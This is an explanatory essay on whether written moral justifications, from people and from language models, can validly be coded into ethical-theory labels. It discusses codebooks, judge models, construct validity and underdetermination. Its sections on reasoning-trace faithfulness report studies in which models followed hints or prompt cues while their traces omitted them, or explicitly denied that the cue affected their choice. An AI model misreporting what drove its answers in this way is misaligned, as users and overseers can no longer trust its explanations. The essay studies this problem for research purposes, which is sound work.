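# Can language models validly sort written moral reasoning into ethical theories?

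## How written moral reasoning is turned into theory labels

Moral philosophers have built general theories of what makes an act right, such as utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Asked why it would be wrong to break a promise or lie to a patient, most people write a sentence or two of reasons without citing a theory. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, also give short reasons. Psychologists and computer scientists study these answers by assigning each one to a theory. They can then count the answers under each theory, compare students with managers or one language model with another, and report that a group leans towards a certain kind of moral reasoning.

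A *justification* is the free text in which a person or model says why an act is right or wrong. A *coder*, in the social science sense, assigns labels to justifications using a *codebook*, a list of labels with definitions and rules for applying them. A *theory label* names an ethical theory. Until recently the coders were people, often students. Since about 2023 researchers have been giving the job to language models, which are called *judge models* in that role.

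### The theories

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it maximises overall well-being. A person should therefore break a promise whenever breaking it would do more good in total than keeping it. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset for testing how well models understand ethics, defines utilitarianism as a whole this way.

Under rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being. Breaking a promise might do some good in a particular case and still be wrong, because a society that accepts a rule of keeping promises does better than one that does not.

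In deontological theories, whether an act is right depends on whether it follows moral norms, and at least some of those norms hold even when breaking them would bring better results. In Kantian deontology, the norms come from reason. A person may act only on a principle that she could will everyone to follow, and may never treat other people merely as tools.

Rossian pluralism, named after the philosopher W. D. Ross, holds that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others, and that none of them reduces to the rest. Each is a *prima facie* duty, which means it settles what to do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. People can determine which duty is weightier only by judging the particular case.

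Virtue ethics starts from character, so the right act is roughly what an honest, brave or generous person would do in the circumstances. A coder looks for statements about what kind of person someone would become by doing the act.

In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, morality depends on what people could justify to one another. An act is wrong if it would violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. Each person's objection counts according to its strength, and small benefits to many people do not simply add up to outweigh one person's serious objection.

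Care ethics, which grew out of work by Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, holds that empathy and attention to the needs of the particular people one has relationships with matter more than general principles.

Codebooks are usually much coarser than this. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Conscience conflict?*, used seven codes: utilitarian, deontological, virtue, care, justice, pragmatism, and unresolved moral conflict. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) has five, including moral relativism, which is a view about the status of moral standards in general, not a theory of which acts are right. Neither codebook has a label for rule utilitarianism, Rossian pluralism, or Scanlon's contractualism.

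### One sentence, several labels

Suppose a survey asks whether a person should keep a promise that has become inconvenient, and someone writes:

> I would keep the promise, because if people broke promises whenever it suited them, nobody could rely on anyone.

A coder could give this sentence several labels. The last clause describes a bad outcome, so utilitarianism is plausible. A coder with a separate label for rule utilitarianism might prefer that, since the outcome follows from what people do in general. Another coder will see Kantian reasoning in "if people broke promises whenever it suited them". Keeping promises is also on Ross's list of duties. A contractualist could read the sentence as an objection that anyone who depends on others might raise, and the words "rely on" may make a coder think of trustworthiness, which is a virtue. Care ethics seems the least likely of the seven,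 though reliance is part of a relationship.

### From answer to percentage

Researchers first ask people or models a question that prompts them to give reasons. *Please explain your response*, a methods guide for researchers who study judgment and decision-making, recommends adding an open text box after the main question of an online survey. Researchers can ask models hundreds of questions in an afternoon. For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 versions of a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, varying the age, gender, fitness, social status and number of the people it could save. Each model answered every version several times, because a model's wording changes from one run to the next. In some runs the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, which is called a *reasoning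 trace*, and in others it chose first and wrote a justification afterwards.

Researchers then have to write the codebook. Samway and colleagues developed theirs by reading about 100 model responses and noting 16 recurring reasons. They filed eight under deontology ("Egalitarianism", "Save the Vulnerable") and eight under consequentialism ("Max Number of Lives", "Max Future Contribution"). Consequentialism is the wider family of outcome-based theories that includes utilitarianism. Hota and Jokinen started from philosophy instead, tying each code to a tradition and its founding thinkers.

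Codes overlap, so a careful codebook also has rules for the overlaps. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports a scheme with 11 broad categories, each with four to eight subtypes. Under one of its rules, effects on relationships count as consequences, and the care label is added only when the text is specifically about caregiving or repairing a relationship. The coder was GPT-5.4 mini, a much newer model than most of the literature uses, but it labelled criteria for grading moral reasoning rather than justifications.

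The coder also needs to know how much text one label covers. This is hardly an issue for a single sentence like the one about promises, but a reasoning trace may run to several paragraphs, with a count of lives in one and an appeal to the law in the next. A researcher can label each sentence, each step of the reasoning or the whole answer. Samway and colleagues used the whole trace and let the judge model list as many rationales as it found relevant. Hota and Jokinen also used the whole answer, but allowed only one code, for the "dominant" style of reasoning. With a single code, the coder has to choose between utilitarian and deontological for the promise sentence instead of assigning both. The scheme for GPT-5.4 mini allows several labels and marks one as primary.

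Next, a human coder is trained, while a judge model is given a prompt containing the labels, their definitions, the text and an instruction. In the prompt used in *One Model, Many Morals*, each framework is defined in a sentence or two, and the judge has to identify which frameworks "are emphasized in the given reasoning". Samway and colleagues used the April 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it to think briefly before classifying and set its temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero.

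Judge models reply in prose, so a program has to extract the labels, a step called parsing. If the reply is "Kantian ethics" and the codebook has only "deontology", someone must have decided beforehand whether the two match. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares ethical judgments by people and models, describes a parsed result with one field for the verdict and others for the reasons, when the output includes them.

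Next, people label a sample by hand, and the model's labels are compared with theirs, which serve as the *reference standard*. On the sample that Samway and colleagues checked, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 0.845, so about 85% of the rationales it assigned were also in the human annotation. Its recall was 0.859, so it found about 86% of the rationales in the human annotation. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.820. It is lower than both, presumably because the researchers calculated F1 for each response or label and then averaged. These scores are respectable for a task with 16 options. But the sample came from only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and only from runs in which the model reasoned before choosing. The study's main finding compares those runs with explanations written after the choice, and the check did not test whether Gemini labels such explanations equally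 well.

What reaches the reader is usually a share. Samway and colleagues subtract the proportion of deontological rationales from the proportion of consequentialist ones:

CDGap = (share consequentialist) − (share deontological)

The score ranges from −1, where every rationale is deontological, to +1, where every one is consequentialist. A trace with the labels "Max Number of Lives", "Egalitarianism" and "Save the Vulnerable" would score 1/3 − 2/3, or about −0.33. The score depends only on the labels, so the wording of a sentence like the one about promises no longer affects it. On this measure, reasoning before the choice leaned deontological, while explanations after it leaned consequentialist. Every model also gave more consequentialist reasons when the two groups differed in size than when they were equal.

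### Scoring by hand

People had been coding moral reasoning for decades before language models were used for it. The best-known system comes from Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who held that moral reasoning develops through six stages, from fear of punishment to self-chosen universal principles. *Measuring Moral Judgment* (Elm and Weber, 1994) describes his Moral Judgment Interview. The interviewer presents a dilemma, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife when he cannot afford it, and asks open questions about what one *should* do and why.

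Scoring an interview by Kohlberg's method takes 17 steps. In the first six, the scorer breaks the interview into separate judgments. In the next eight, she matches each judgment with standard examples from a manual, and in the last three she works out a stage. Kohlberg's codes are stages, not ethical theories, but his scorers also could not assign a code from a word such as "law" alone. Someone who says that Heinz should obey the law may care about social order, which is Stage 4 reasoning, or may be afraid of jail, which is Stage 2.

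Elm and Weber judge the method's reliability to be well within accepted limits, but acknowledge that it takes time to learn and use. James Weber had already written an abbreviated scoring guide because the full procedure was so cumbersome. The psychologist James Rest avoided free text. In his Defining Issues Test, people rate and rank ready-made statements, and their score is calculated from their answers. This measures something different from Kohlberg's interview. People recognise sophisticated reasons more easily than they produce them, so Rest's test tends to credit them with more advanced reasoning than the interview does.

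*What We Talk About When We Talk About Morality* (Wheeler and Laham, 2016) came closer to today's theory labels by sorting justifications into deontological, consequentialist and emotive. Participants read about five kinds of moral violation: harm to others, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity, such as unconventional sexual practices. In one study they chose a justification from a list, and in the other they wrote their own. Wheeler explains that an appeal to a rule or principle counted as deontological, an appeal to results (someone got hurt) as consequentialist, and an appeal to feeling (it makes people angry) as emotive. People preferred consequentialist appeals for harm and unfairness. They used emotive appeals more often for disloyalty, disrespect and sanctity, and deontological appeals were also common for sanctity. Because participants were asked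 to persuade somebody else, the labels describe the arguments they thought would work, which may differ from their own reasons.

*Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of how well human coders agree on moral content. (This is René Weber, a communication researcher, not Elm's co-author.) The coders read political news articles and named the most prominent moral concern, from a list much like the five kinds above. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, average agreement between pairs of coders ranged from 0.09 to 0.21. Earlier studies had reported 0.73 to 1.00, but Weber and colleagues suspect that the coders in those studies had not worked independently enough. Students from honours seminars on the theory did only slightly better than the more than 200 others who had taken an hour of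 online instruction. News articles are a hard case because reporters avoid open moralising, whereas a justification at least states a reason. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that trained people will find the same moral content in the same text.

### Why researchers turned to models

Hand coding is slow, and Hudde and Taflinger (2026) point out in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* that many existing surveys contain open answers nobody has analysed because the work would cost too much. They coded answers from 1,419 young Americans by hand, using 15 codes they had devised, and then gave the same instructions to two master's students and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The most advanced models matched the researchers' labels better than the students did, and improved further when given 200 coded answers to learn from.

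Hudde and Taflinger's study was about dating across party lines, so it is evidence about coding opinions rather than recognising ethical theories. A code such as "unwilling because we would argue about politics" can be read from a text much more directly than "rule utilitarian" can. Hudde and Taflinger also did the interpretive work themselves, including developing the codebook, and used the models only to apply it.

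Scale matters even more in studies of models. Hota and Jokinen coded 300 model answers by hand. Samway and colleagues ran 640 dilemmas five times each on many models, which produced 3,200 responses per model.

Researchers therefore now have both human answers and reasoning traces to code. Human answers tend to be short. They averaged 15 words in the dating survey, compared with 19 in the sentence about promises. Traces are much longer and often contain several conflicting considerations. A model also writes its trace before making a choice, while survey respondents usually write about a choice they have just made.

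## What a theory label is supposed to measure

A researcher who reports that 60% of a model's justifications are deontological has counted the labels assigned to them. The figure may reflect the model's wording, its reasons for choosing, or its general view of ethics, and any one of these can be deontological when the others are not. Psychologists have dealt with the same difficulty for decades, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety.

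### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the problem its standard form. A *construct* is an attribute that researchers postulate to explain how people perform on a test. Construct validity matters when a researcher interprets a score as a measure of something that has no accepted measure to check it against. An employer who hires people by their scores on a block puzzle, and only wants to know whether high scorers do good work, doesn't need a construct because they can compare the scores with job performance directly.

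Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Nobody needs to defend the correlation as a fact about sweating. But someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider that it may measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl would then look at other results. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends, and the scores are unrelated to career aims and social class, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

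Theory labels need this kind of support too, because no instrument shows which ethical theory a person holds. A human coder's opinion is not automatically better than the label it is meant to check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they doubt that this behavior is a better sign of rigidity than the test result.

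Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. He counted any coding of behaviour as a score, so theory labels count too. Labels that validly describe what a model wrote may therefore not validly describe how it chooses. Messick also named two ways a measure can fail. In *construct underrepresentation*, it leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the scores vary with something else, as when a history test is so hard to read that it partly measures reading ability.

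Researchers can support an interpretation with several kinds of evidence. Content evidence concerns whether the codes cover the reasons given. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) used 17 codes for the reasons models give when choosing which of two groups to save. It added six more, including duty, honesty and preventing harm, for a set of everyday dilemmas called DailyDilemmas. In the 200 sampled DailyDilemmas traces where the prompt contained nothing meant to sway the model, four of the new codes covered 88% of the main reasons, so the original 17 would have missed most of them.

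Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Suppose the people who wrote the justifications also rate how strongly they agree that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they do. If the labels are valid, people whose justifications are labeled deontological should agree more strongly, on average, than the rest.

Discriminant evidence shows that the label does not depend on something irrelevant, such as the verdict. For example, one person might refuse to push a man in front of a train because killing is forbidden, while another might divert a train because a signalman has a duty to protect the workers on the line. Both appeal to duty, so a coder who marks the second answer utilitarian because more people survive is labeling the choice rather than the reason.

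Predictive evidence for a theory label shows that the label forecasts something, such as the writer's later behaviour. If someone gives a deontological reason for keeping a promise, they should be more likely than other people to keep the next promise when breaking it would do slightly more good. Researchers who test judge models often use "predictive validity" more narrowly. In *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, Bunt, Goddard and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, code reported speech in diaries, requests for clarification in online conversations, and harm described in hospital complaints. They labelled 1,500 texts by hand for each task, developed their prompts on a third of them and used the rest for a final test of predictive validity. They concluded that GPT-4o can be a valid coder if researchers check its work in several ways. The final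 test measured how well GPT-4o predicted the human labels, and the study did not test whether the labels forecast what the writers would do next.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) objects to the emphasis on correlations. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age, but shoe size is not a valid measure of vocabulary, because vocabulary does not affect it. If ordinary people hold no ethical theory, a label that claims to identify theirs is invalid by this stricter standard, however well it correlates with other measures.

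### Four claims behind one label

Suppose a nurse answers a survey question about whether she should report a colleague who came to work drunk. She writes, "I have to report him. It's my duty," and a coder labels this deontological. The label could describe her words, her stated reason, her actual reason, or the theory she accepts.

The claim about words is the safest because it assumes only that the coder has a sensible list of duty words, and anyone can check it by rereading the text. But it is nearly uninformative. "My manager says it's my duty, but nobody got hurt, so I'd let it go" contains the word "duty" but reaches the opposite verdict because nobody got hurt. "I told her I'd be there, so I'm going" contains no word from the list, but the promise is plainly the reason.

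Saying that the nurse offers duty as a reason assumes that the coder has understood the sentence as the nurse meant it, including any irony, quotation or denial. Competent readers could show that the coder misunderstood it, and so could the nurse, by explaining that she used "duty" as shorthand for the danger to patients.

A claim about what moved the nurse requires much more, namely that she is sincere and knows why she reached her verdict. Experiments can provide evidence against such a claim. If she would report a colleague she dislikes but protect a friend who did the same thing, duty was at most part of the explanation. Researchers can also remove the duty from the case and see whether her verdict changes. An unchanged verdict would not prove that duty played no part, because she may have had two reasons, each sufficient alone.

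Finally, the label may mean that she accepts a deontological theory, in which duty is basic and can hold even when ignoring it would bring better results. She would refute this claim by saying that nurses have this duty only because reporting saves lives, and that she would drop it wherever it did not. The claim does not follow from the previous one, since a committed utilitarian can act from a habit of duty and a committed Kantian can act from fear of losing her job. It is also unclear whether a text this short could ever single out one theory.

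Ordinary people may not hold an ethical theory for a label to identify. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, see little reason to think that people outside philosophy form their moral judgments by applying one. They instead expect people to have tendencies that resemble a theory to varying degrees, and in some respects but not others. They also cite evidence that people who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract do not usually reject the deontological principles that conflict with them.

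### Do people know their own reasons?

Much of the interest in theory labels depends on inferring the *operative* reason, the one that produced the judgment, from the stated reason. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave a reason to doubt this inference. They asked shoppers to compare four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they said they preferred it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had mattered.

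Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model (2001) applies a similar idea to ethics. It holds that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and reason about them afterwards, often to persuade somebody else. Part of the evidence is what Haidt calls moral dumbfounding, in which people confidently condemn a disgusting act but cannot give an adequate reason. Cushman and Greene (2011) suggest that philosophers who look for principles to fit their intuitions about cases may be doing something continuous with this after-the-fact reasoning.

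Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, compared people's moral judgments with their written justifications, which were much like the answers that language models now classify. About 5,000 visitors to a website read dilemmas about a runaway train. In one, Denise can turn the train away from five people and towards one, and 89% of respondents thought this permissible. In another, Frank can stop the train by shoving a heavy man in front of it, and only 11% thought this permissible.

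The researchers then examined how 597 people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's justified the contrast. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or relied on invented facts, such as the man on the track being careless. Of the other 330 people, 70% did not cite any factual difference between the two cases as their reason, though even the agent's gender would have counted.

Some of those who failed cited the numbers for Denise (five lives against one) and a prohibition for Frank (killing is wrong), without saying why the numbers no longer mattered. A coder would label the first answer utilitarian and the second deontological. Both labels fit the text, but they don't explain why the same person counted lives in only one case.

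A second pair of dilemmas isolated the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that causing harm as a side effect may be permissible where using the same harm as a means is not. In both cases a man throws a switch and one person dies instead of five. When the death was a side effect, 72% of respondents accepted the act, compared with 56% when it was the means. Only 23 people who judged the cases differently gave usable explanations, and 20 of them could not identify the difference.

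These results are weaker evidence against stated reasons than they first appear. Hauser and colleagues excluded almost half of the answers in the larger sample, and explaining a contrast between two cases is harder than giving a reason for one verdict. People who cannot say why Frank's case is different may still have accepted Denise's act because it saved more lives, just as they wrote. *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) found that people generally mentioned two principles that guided their judgments: that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, and that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. They generally did not mention the difference between means and side effects. So a justification can be a fair guide to some of the reasons behind a judgment but omit others.

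### Do reasoning traces reveal what drove the answer?

A model's reasoning trace may be better evidence, since the model writes it before answering. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer. It advises researchers who use traces as evidence to test whether they are faithful and report the result.

In one common test, researchers put a misleading hint in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often gave the answer suggested by the hint without mentioning the hint in the trace. The review also cites 2025 work in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed the written steps to solve the problem. This offers little reassurance about moral dilemmas, because a model hardly needs written steps to prefer saving six people to saving five.

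*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two conditions for a faithful reasoning trace. The trace must be sufficient, meaning that its contents determine the answer, and necessary, meaning that the model uses it to reach the answer. Sufficiency alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a trace that argues for saving the larger group will match an answer that saves it even if the model based that answer directly on the numbers in the prompt.

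Models may also keep writing after their answer is fixed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when a trace states an answer with an estimate of when the model internally committed to it. The two often differed across nine open-weight models and seven reasoning benchmarks, and most often the model had committed first. In those cases, the text between that point and the stated answer resembles a justification written afterwards. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the estimate covers only when the model committed to an answer, not why.

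Explanations that come after the trace have a similar problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that reasoning in the trace can influence a model's output without the model acknowledging it. But these findings don't establish how faithful traces about moral dilemmas are. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so results from mathematics or planted hints may not carry over.

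The method in *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to be self-consistent, is closer to what moral coding needs. The researcher finds the factor described as decisive in the trace, changes it in the prompt and checks whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied. If the decisive factor was a promise, the model should be able to choose differently once the promise is removed from the prompt.

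### The influence audit

Blandfort and colleagues studied moral choices directly by asking five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 from late 2025, which of two groups to save. They then repeated the question with a short cue favouring one group, such as a user's stated preference, and again with the cue reversed. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they reran the original question.

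They also used a judge model to code the reasons in the traces. For DailyDilemmas the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, also from late 2025, and it read traces from DeepSeek V3.2 only. It marked each possible rationale as "not mentioned", "mentioned but not acted on" or "mentioned and acted on", and chose one as primary. They instructed the judge to use "acted on" whenever the trace presented the rationale as the basis for the decision, even if the actual choice did not fit. All three codes therefore concern stated reasons, which may differ from the reasons that produced the choice. The results still depend heavily on whether one counts reasons that are mentioned or reasons that the argument relies on. Duty appeared in about half of the traces but was the primary rationale in only about 14% of those written without a cue. Counting every mention would therefore make DeepSeek look more than three times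 as deontological as counting only primary rationales.

A theory label can correctly describe a model's argument even when the argument doesn't support the model's choice. In the rescue task, "consequentialist" accurately describes the argument in 38 traces that gave saving more lives as the main reason, although the model had chosen the smaller group without any cue. DeepSeek wrote 36 of these traces, apparently after confusing the two options.

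Sometimes the cues backfired. GPT-5.2 saved the young group in about 57% of trials without a cue, and in about 70% after a user said they would prefer to save the old. In a follow-up with reasoning switched off, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the decision and whether it had worked. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, classified the replies. Where cues had significantly backfired, 78% of the replies identified the cue and denied that it had any effect. One GPT-5.2 reply included the sentence "I still picked B because it saves more people", which a coder would label consequentialist. Of the 5,200 replies in the cases where cues backfired, only 100 came from DeepSeek, and 92 of those admitted the effect.

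The 78% should not be read as the share of false denials, because a cue that moves a rate from 57% to 70% may change as few as 13 choices in every 100. In that case, the model would have made the other 87 choices anyway. A denial is false in all 100 cases only if "affecting" a choice means changing its probability. The audit does show that a model's account of a single choice can omit an influence that is obvious across many choices.

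The traces were still somewhat informative. The shift towards the favoured group tended to be larger when the trace contained a statement that the model would follow the cue, and the median shift was zero when the trace contained an argument against the cue. But some traces with no mention of the cue came with large shifts.

### When "utilitarian" meant something else

Psychologists attached a theory's name to the wrong construct well before anyone used language models as coders. In a large body of research on dilemmas like Frank's, they called a judgment utilitarian if it favoured killing one person to save several. But utilitarianism also requires impartial concern for everyone's well-being. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies, with Americans recruited online, that tested whether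 people who accepted the sacrifice showed that concern elsewhere.

| Study | People | Compared with accepting the sacrifice | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Leniency about dishonesty at work | 0.25 |
| 1 | 194 | Psychopathic traits | 0.29 |
| 2 | 283 | Share of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | −0.12 |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all humanity | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 3 | 190 | Belief in duties to poor countries and future generations | 0.01 (not significant) |

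In the fourth study, 232 people also judged seven cases in which the impartial option clearly did more good, such as saving several children abroad instead of one at home. Their wrongness ratings for these cases were unrelated to their ratings for sacrifice (a correlation of −0.04).

These correlations are weak, and samples of about 200 could miss a small positive link. In the fourth study, people who accepted the sacrifice were slightly more willing to put the greater good before family or country, though this link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. Participants could also donate up to a dollar of real money, but the amount they gave was unrelated even to their impartial judgments, so it provides little evidence either way. The overall pattern is still hard to reconcile with the old label. If accepting the sacrifice expressed a general concern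 for the greater good, that concern should have appeared more clearly in at least one of the other measures.

In Messick's terms, the dilemmas underrepresent utilitarianism because they leave out impartial concern, and they introduce irrelevant variance because some people are less troubled by harming others. *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that an egoist, who cares only about his own good, rejects many of the moral rules that a utilitarian rejects.

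*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* later measured the two parts separately, as willingness to harm some people to benefit others and impartial concern for everyone. The two were independent in the general population but closely associated among moral philosophers. Accepting the sacrifice may therefore be a reasonable sign of utilitarian views in philosophers but a poor one in other people.

These psychologists labelled choices, whereas a judge model can read the reasons. That helps when a writer says whose welfare counts and whether there are limits on pursuing it. A writer who says only that "five lives are worth more than one" has specified neither. Kahane and colleagues note that preferring to save more people, other things being equal, is a common view and does not amount to utilitarianism. A coder who applies the utilitarian label whenever a text mentions numbers repeats the earlier mistake.

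### Claiming less

Researchers can reply that they meant only to describe the reasons people and models state, not to identify hidden causes or personal philosophies. This reply avoids most of the objections above. Hauser's respondents did cite the number of lives, whatever produced their judgments, and an appeal to duty in a trace is still a stated reason even if the model had already reached its answer.

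Stated reasons are also worth studying for their own sake. A chatbot's arguments may persuade people who ask it for advice, whether or not those arguments caused its answer.

Labels read this way do not support many of the most interesting conclusions. On this reading, Samway and colleagues' contrast between reasoning before and after a choice is a difference between two kinds of text, and does not show that models decide by one theory and defend their choices with another. A researcher also cannot predict from the labels alone what a model will do in a new case.

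The descriptive claim also needs its own evidence, because a coder can mistake a rejected reason for an endorsed one, or label the text by its verdict instead of its reasoning. "Deontological" is a misleading name for a code that means only that the writer cited a duty, since a utilitarian can cite one too. "Appeals to duty" would be more accurate, and readers would be less likely to take it for a claim about the writer's theory.

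## Whether a short justification can point to one theory

Suppose a writer is sincere and knows her own reasons. A coder who wants to name her theory still has only what she wrote to go on, and that may be one sentence. There is a simple argument that one sentence is rarely enough:

1. An ethical theory states a *criterion of rightness*, an account of what makes acts right in every case.
2. A justification usually states a *consideration*, one feature of the case that counts for or against the act.
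3. Supporters of rival theories accept the same considerations.
4. So the text of a justification does not usually determine which theory its writer holds.

Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence fits more than one theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example from ethics. Some theologians have held that right acts are those that accord with God's will, and that God, being good, wants people to produce as much happiness as possible. They agree with secular utilitarians about which acts are right but disagree about why.

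The first premise fits utilitarianism well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general account of consequentialism, the rightness of an act depends *only* on consequences, and most justifications don't include that restriction. The premise fits other theories less well, since Ross gave a list of duties with no formula for weighing them, and many virtue ethicists are more interested in how to live than in a test for single acts. This looser fit doesn't help the coder much, because a list of duties also goes far beyond the one reason in the text.

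The second premise has clear exceptions. "Lying is wrong no matter what good comes of it" and "The only question is how much suffering it causes" are short, but they each make a claim about every case. Taken literally, the first is incompatible with act utilitarianism and the second with Ross's theory. A coder can learn more about a writer's theory from phrases like "no matter what", "even if" and "only because" than from words like "duty" or "outcome". But people exaggerate, and someone who writes "no matter what" may never have considered cases like lying to a murderer about where a victim is hiding.

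The third premise is strongest for considerations about promises. Brad Hooker, who defends rule consequentialism, points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* that his theory supports rules against attacking innocent people, stealing, lying and breaking promises, and that Ross's pluralists, some Kantians and some contractualists support the same rules. The premise is much weaker for a reason like "he deserves to suffer, even if it does nobody any good". A utilitarian who thinks that only happiness matters cannot accept that as a basic reason, so it gives a coder some evidence about which theory the writer is using.

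### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A writer may describe exactly how she decided without revealing her criterion of rightness. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. Critics had objected that nobody could apply act utilitarianism in practice, and Bales replied that this counts against using it as a decision procedure but not against its criterion of rightness.

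Most consequentialists accept the distinction. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker lists four reasons why they advise against calculating the consequences of each act. People often don't know what the consequences will be, and finding out may take more effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially in their own favour. And if everyone calculated, people might lose trust in each other, fearing that others would steal or break promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best. Philosophers dispute this last reason, but most accept the conclusion. Hooker explains that consequentialists should recommend that people decide mainly by following rules, even though act consequentialists don't think those rules play any part in making acts right.

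Hooker's fourth reason is almost the same as the earlier example, "I would keep the promise, because if people broke promises whenever it suited them, nobody could rely on anyone." An act utilitarian could therefore sincerely write that sentence to explain why she doesn't reconsider a promise every time it becomes inconvenient. She would still believe that the right act is the one that does the most good.

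Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a husband, Juan, whose answer changes when a friend presses him. Asked about his great concern for his wife, Linda, Juan says that he loves her and that, after all they have been through, it is almost a part of him to do things for her. Most coders would classify this answer as care ethics. The friend then asks about all the needier people Juan could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his and Linda's, that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was neediest, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out.

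Railton suggests that Juan may be a *sophisticated consequentialist*, someone who is committed to living in the way that does the most good but sees no need to make decisions by thinking about the good. Juan's love for Linda is real, and his first answer is true. But he would look for a different sort of life if he came to think this one was morally indefensible, and his first answer doesn't show this. Railton adds that the details would need filling in, so even the two answers together are not quite enough to identify Juan's theory.

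Even a long text can be hard to assign to one theory. G. E. Moore published two books on ethics, in 1903 and 1912, and scholars have classified him both as an act consequentialist and as a rule consequentialist. According to Hooker, Moore combined an act-consequentialist criterion with an unusually strict insistence on following rules in practice. Moore's texts are clear enough on both points. Scholars classify him differently because they apply the labels to different parts of his theory, and two coders can do the same with a sentence about promises.

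### What people mean by "if everyone did that"

The promise sentence appeals to what would happen if everybody acted this way. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) call this way of judging *universalization* and test whether ordinary people use it.

In the main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook becomes available. Two people could use it without harm, but if more than seven did, the fish would die out. John wants to use it and knows that none of the others will. In the first version, the others have no interest in the hook. In the second, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish.

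John's fishing does no harm in either version, so a person who looks only at the results of his act should judge the two alike. A person who universalizes instead compares U(0), how well things go when nobody uses the hook, with U(*n*), how well they go when *n* people use it, where *n* is the number who would use it if they felt free to. She should therefore object only in the second version. In the experiment, 76% of participants found John's act acceptable in the first version and 44% in the second, which suggests that about a third of them were universalizing. Copying the neighbours' restraint doesn't alone explain the difference, because in a follow-up where all the neighbours abstained out of attachment to traditional fishing, 93% accepted John's act when the lake could not be overfished and 51% when it could.

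But people accept the phrase as an explanation much more readily than they use it to reach a judgment. Another group read the second version, and 86% agreed that "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" was a convincing explanation of why John's act was wrong. They had to assume the act was wrong, so the 86% is not directly comparable with the estimate of a third. In a separate study, though, participants also found the phrase convincing in 52% of their responses to stories about direct harm, such as hitting someone. For those stories, 90% accepted the harm itself as the explanation. So a writer may add "imagine if everyone did that" to a judgment she reached in some other way.

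When a writer does universalize, the reasoning could still fit several theories. Levine and colleagues trace the idea to Kant and to rule utilitarians, and find a similar idea in contractualism. They leave open whether people ask which rule would be best for everyone or which rule everyone would agree to. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, classifies universalization as contractualist, but defines contractualism so broadly that Kant counts as one of its founders.

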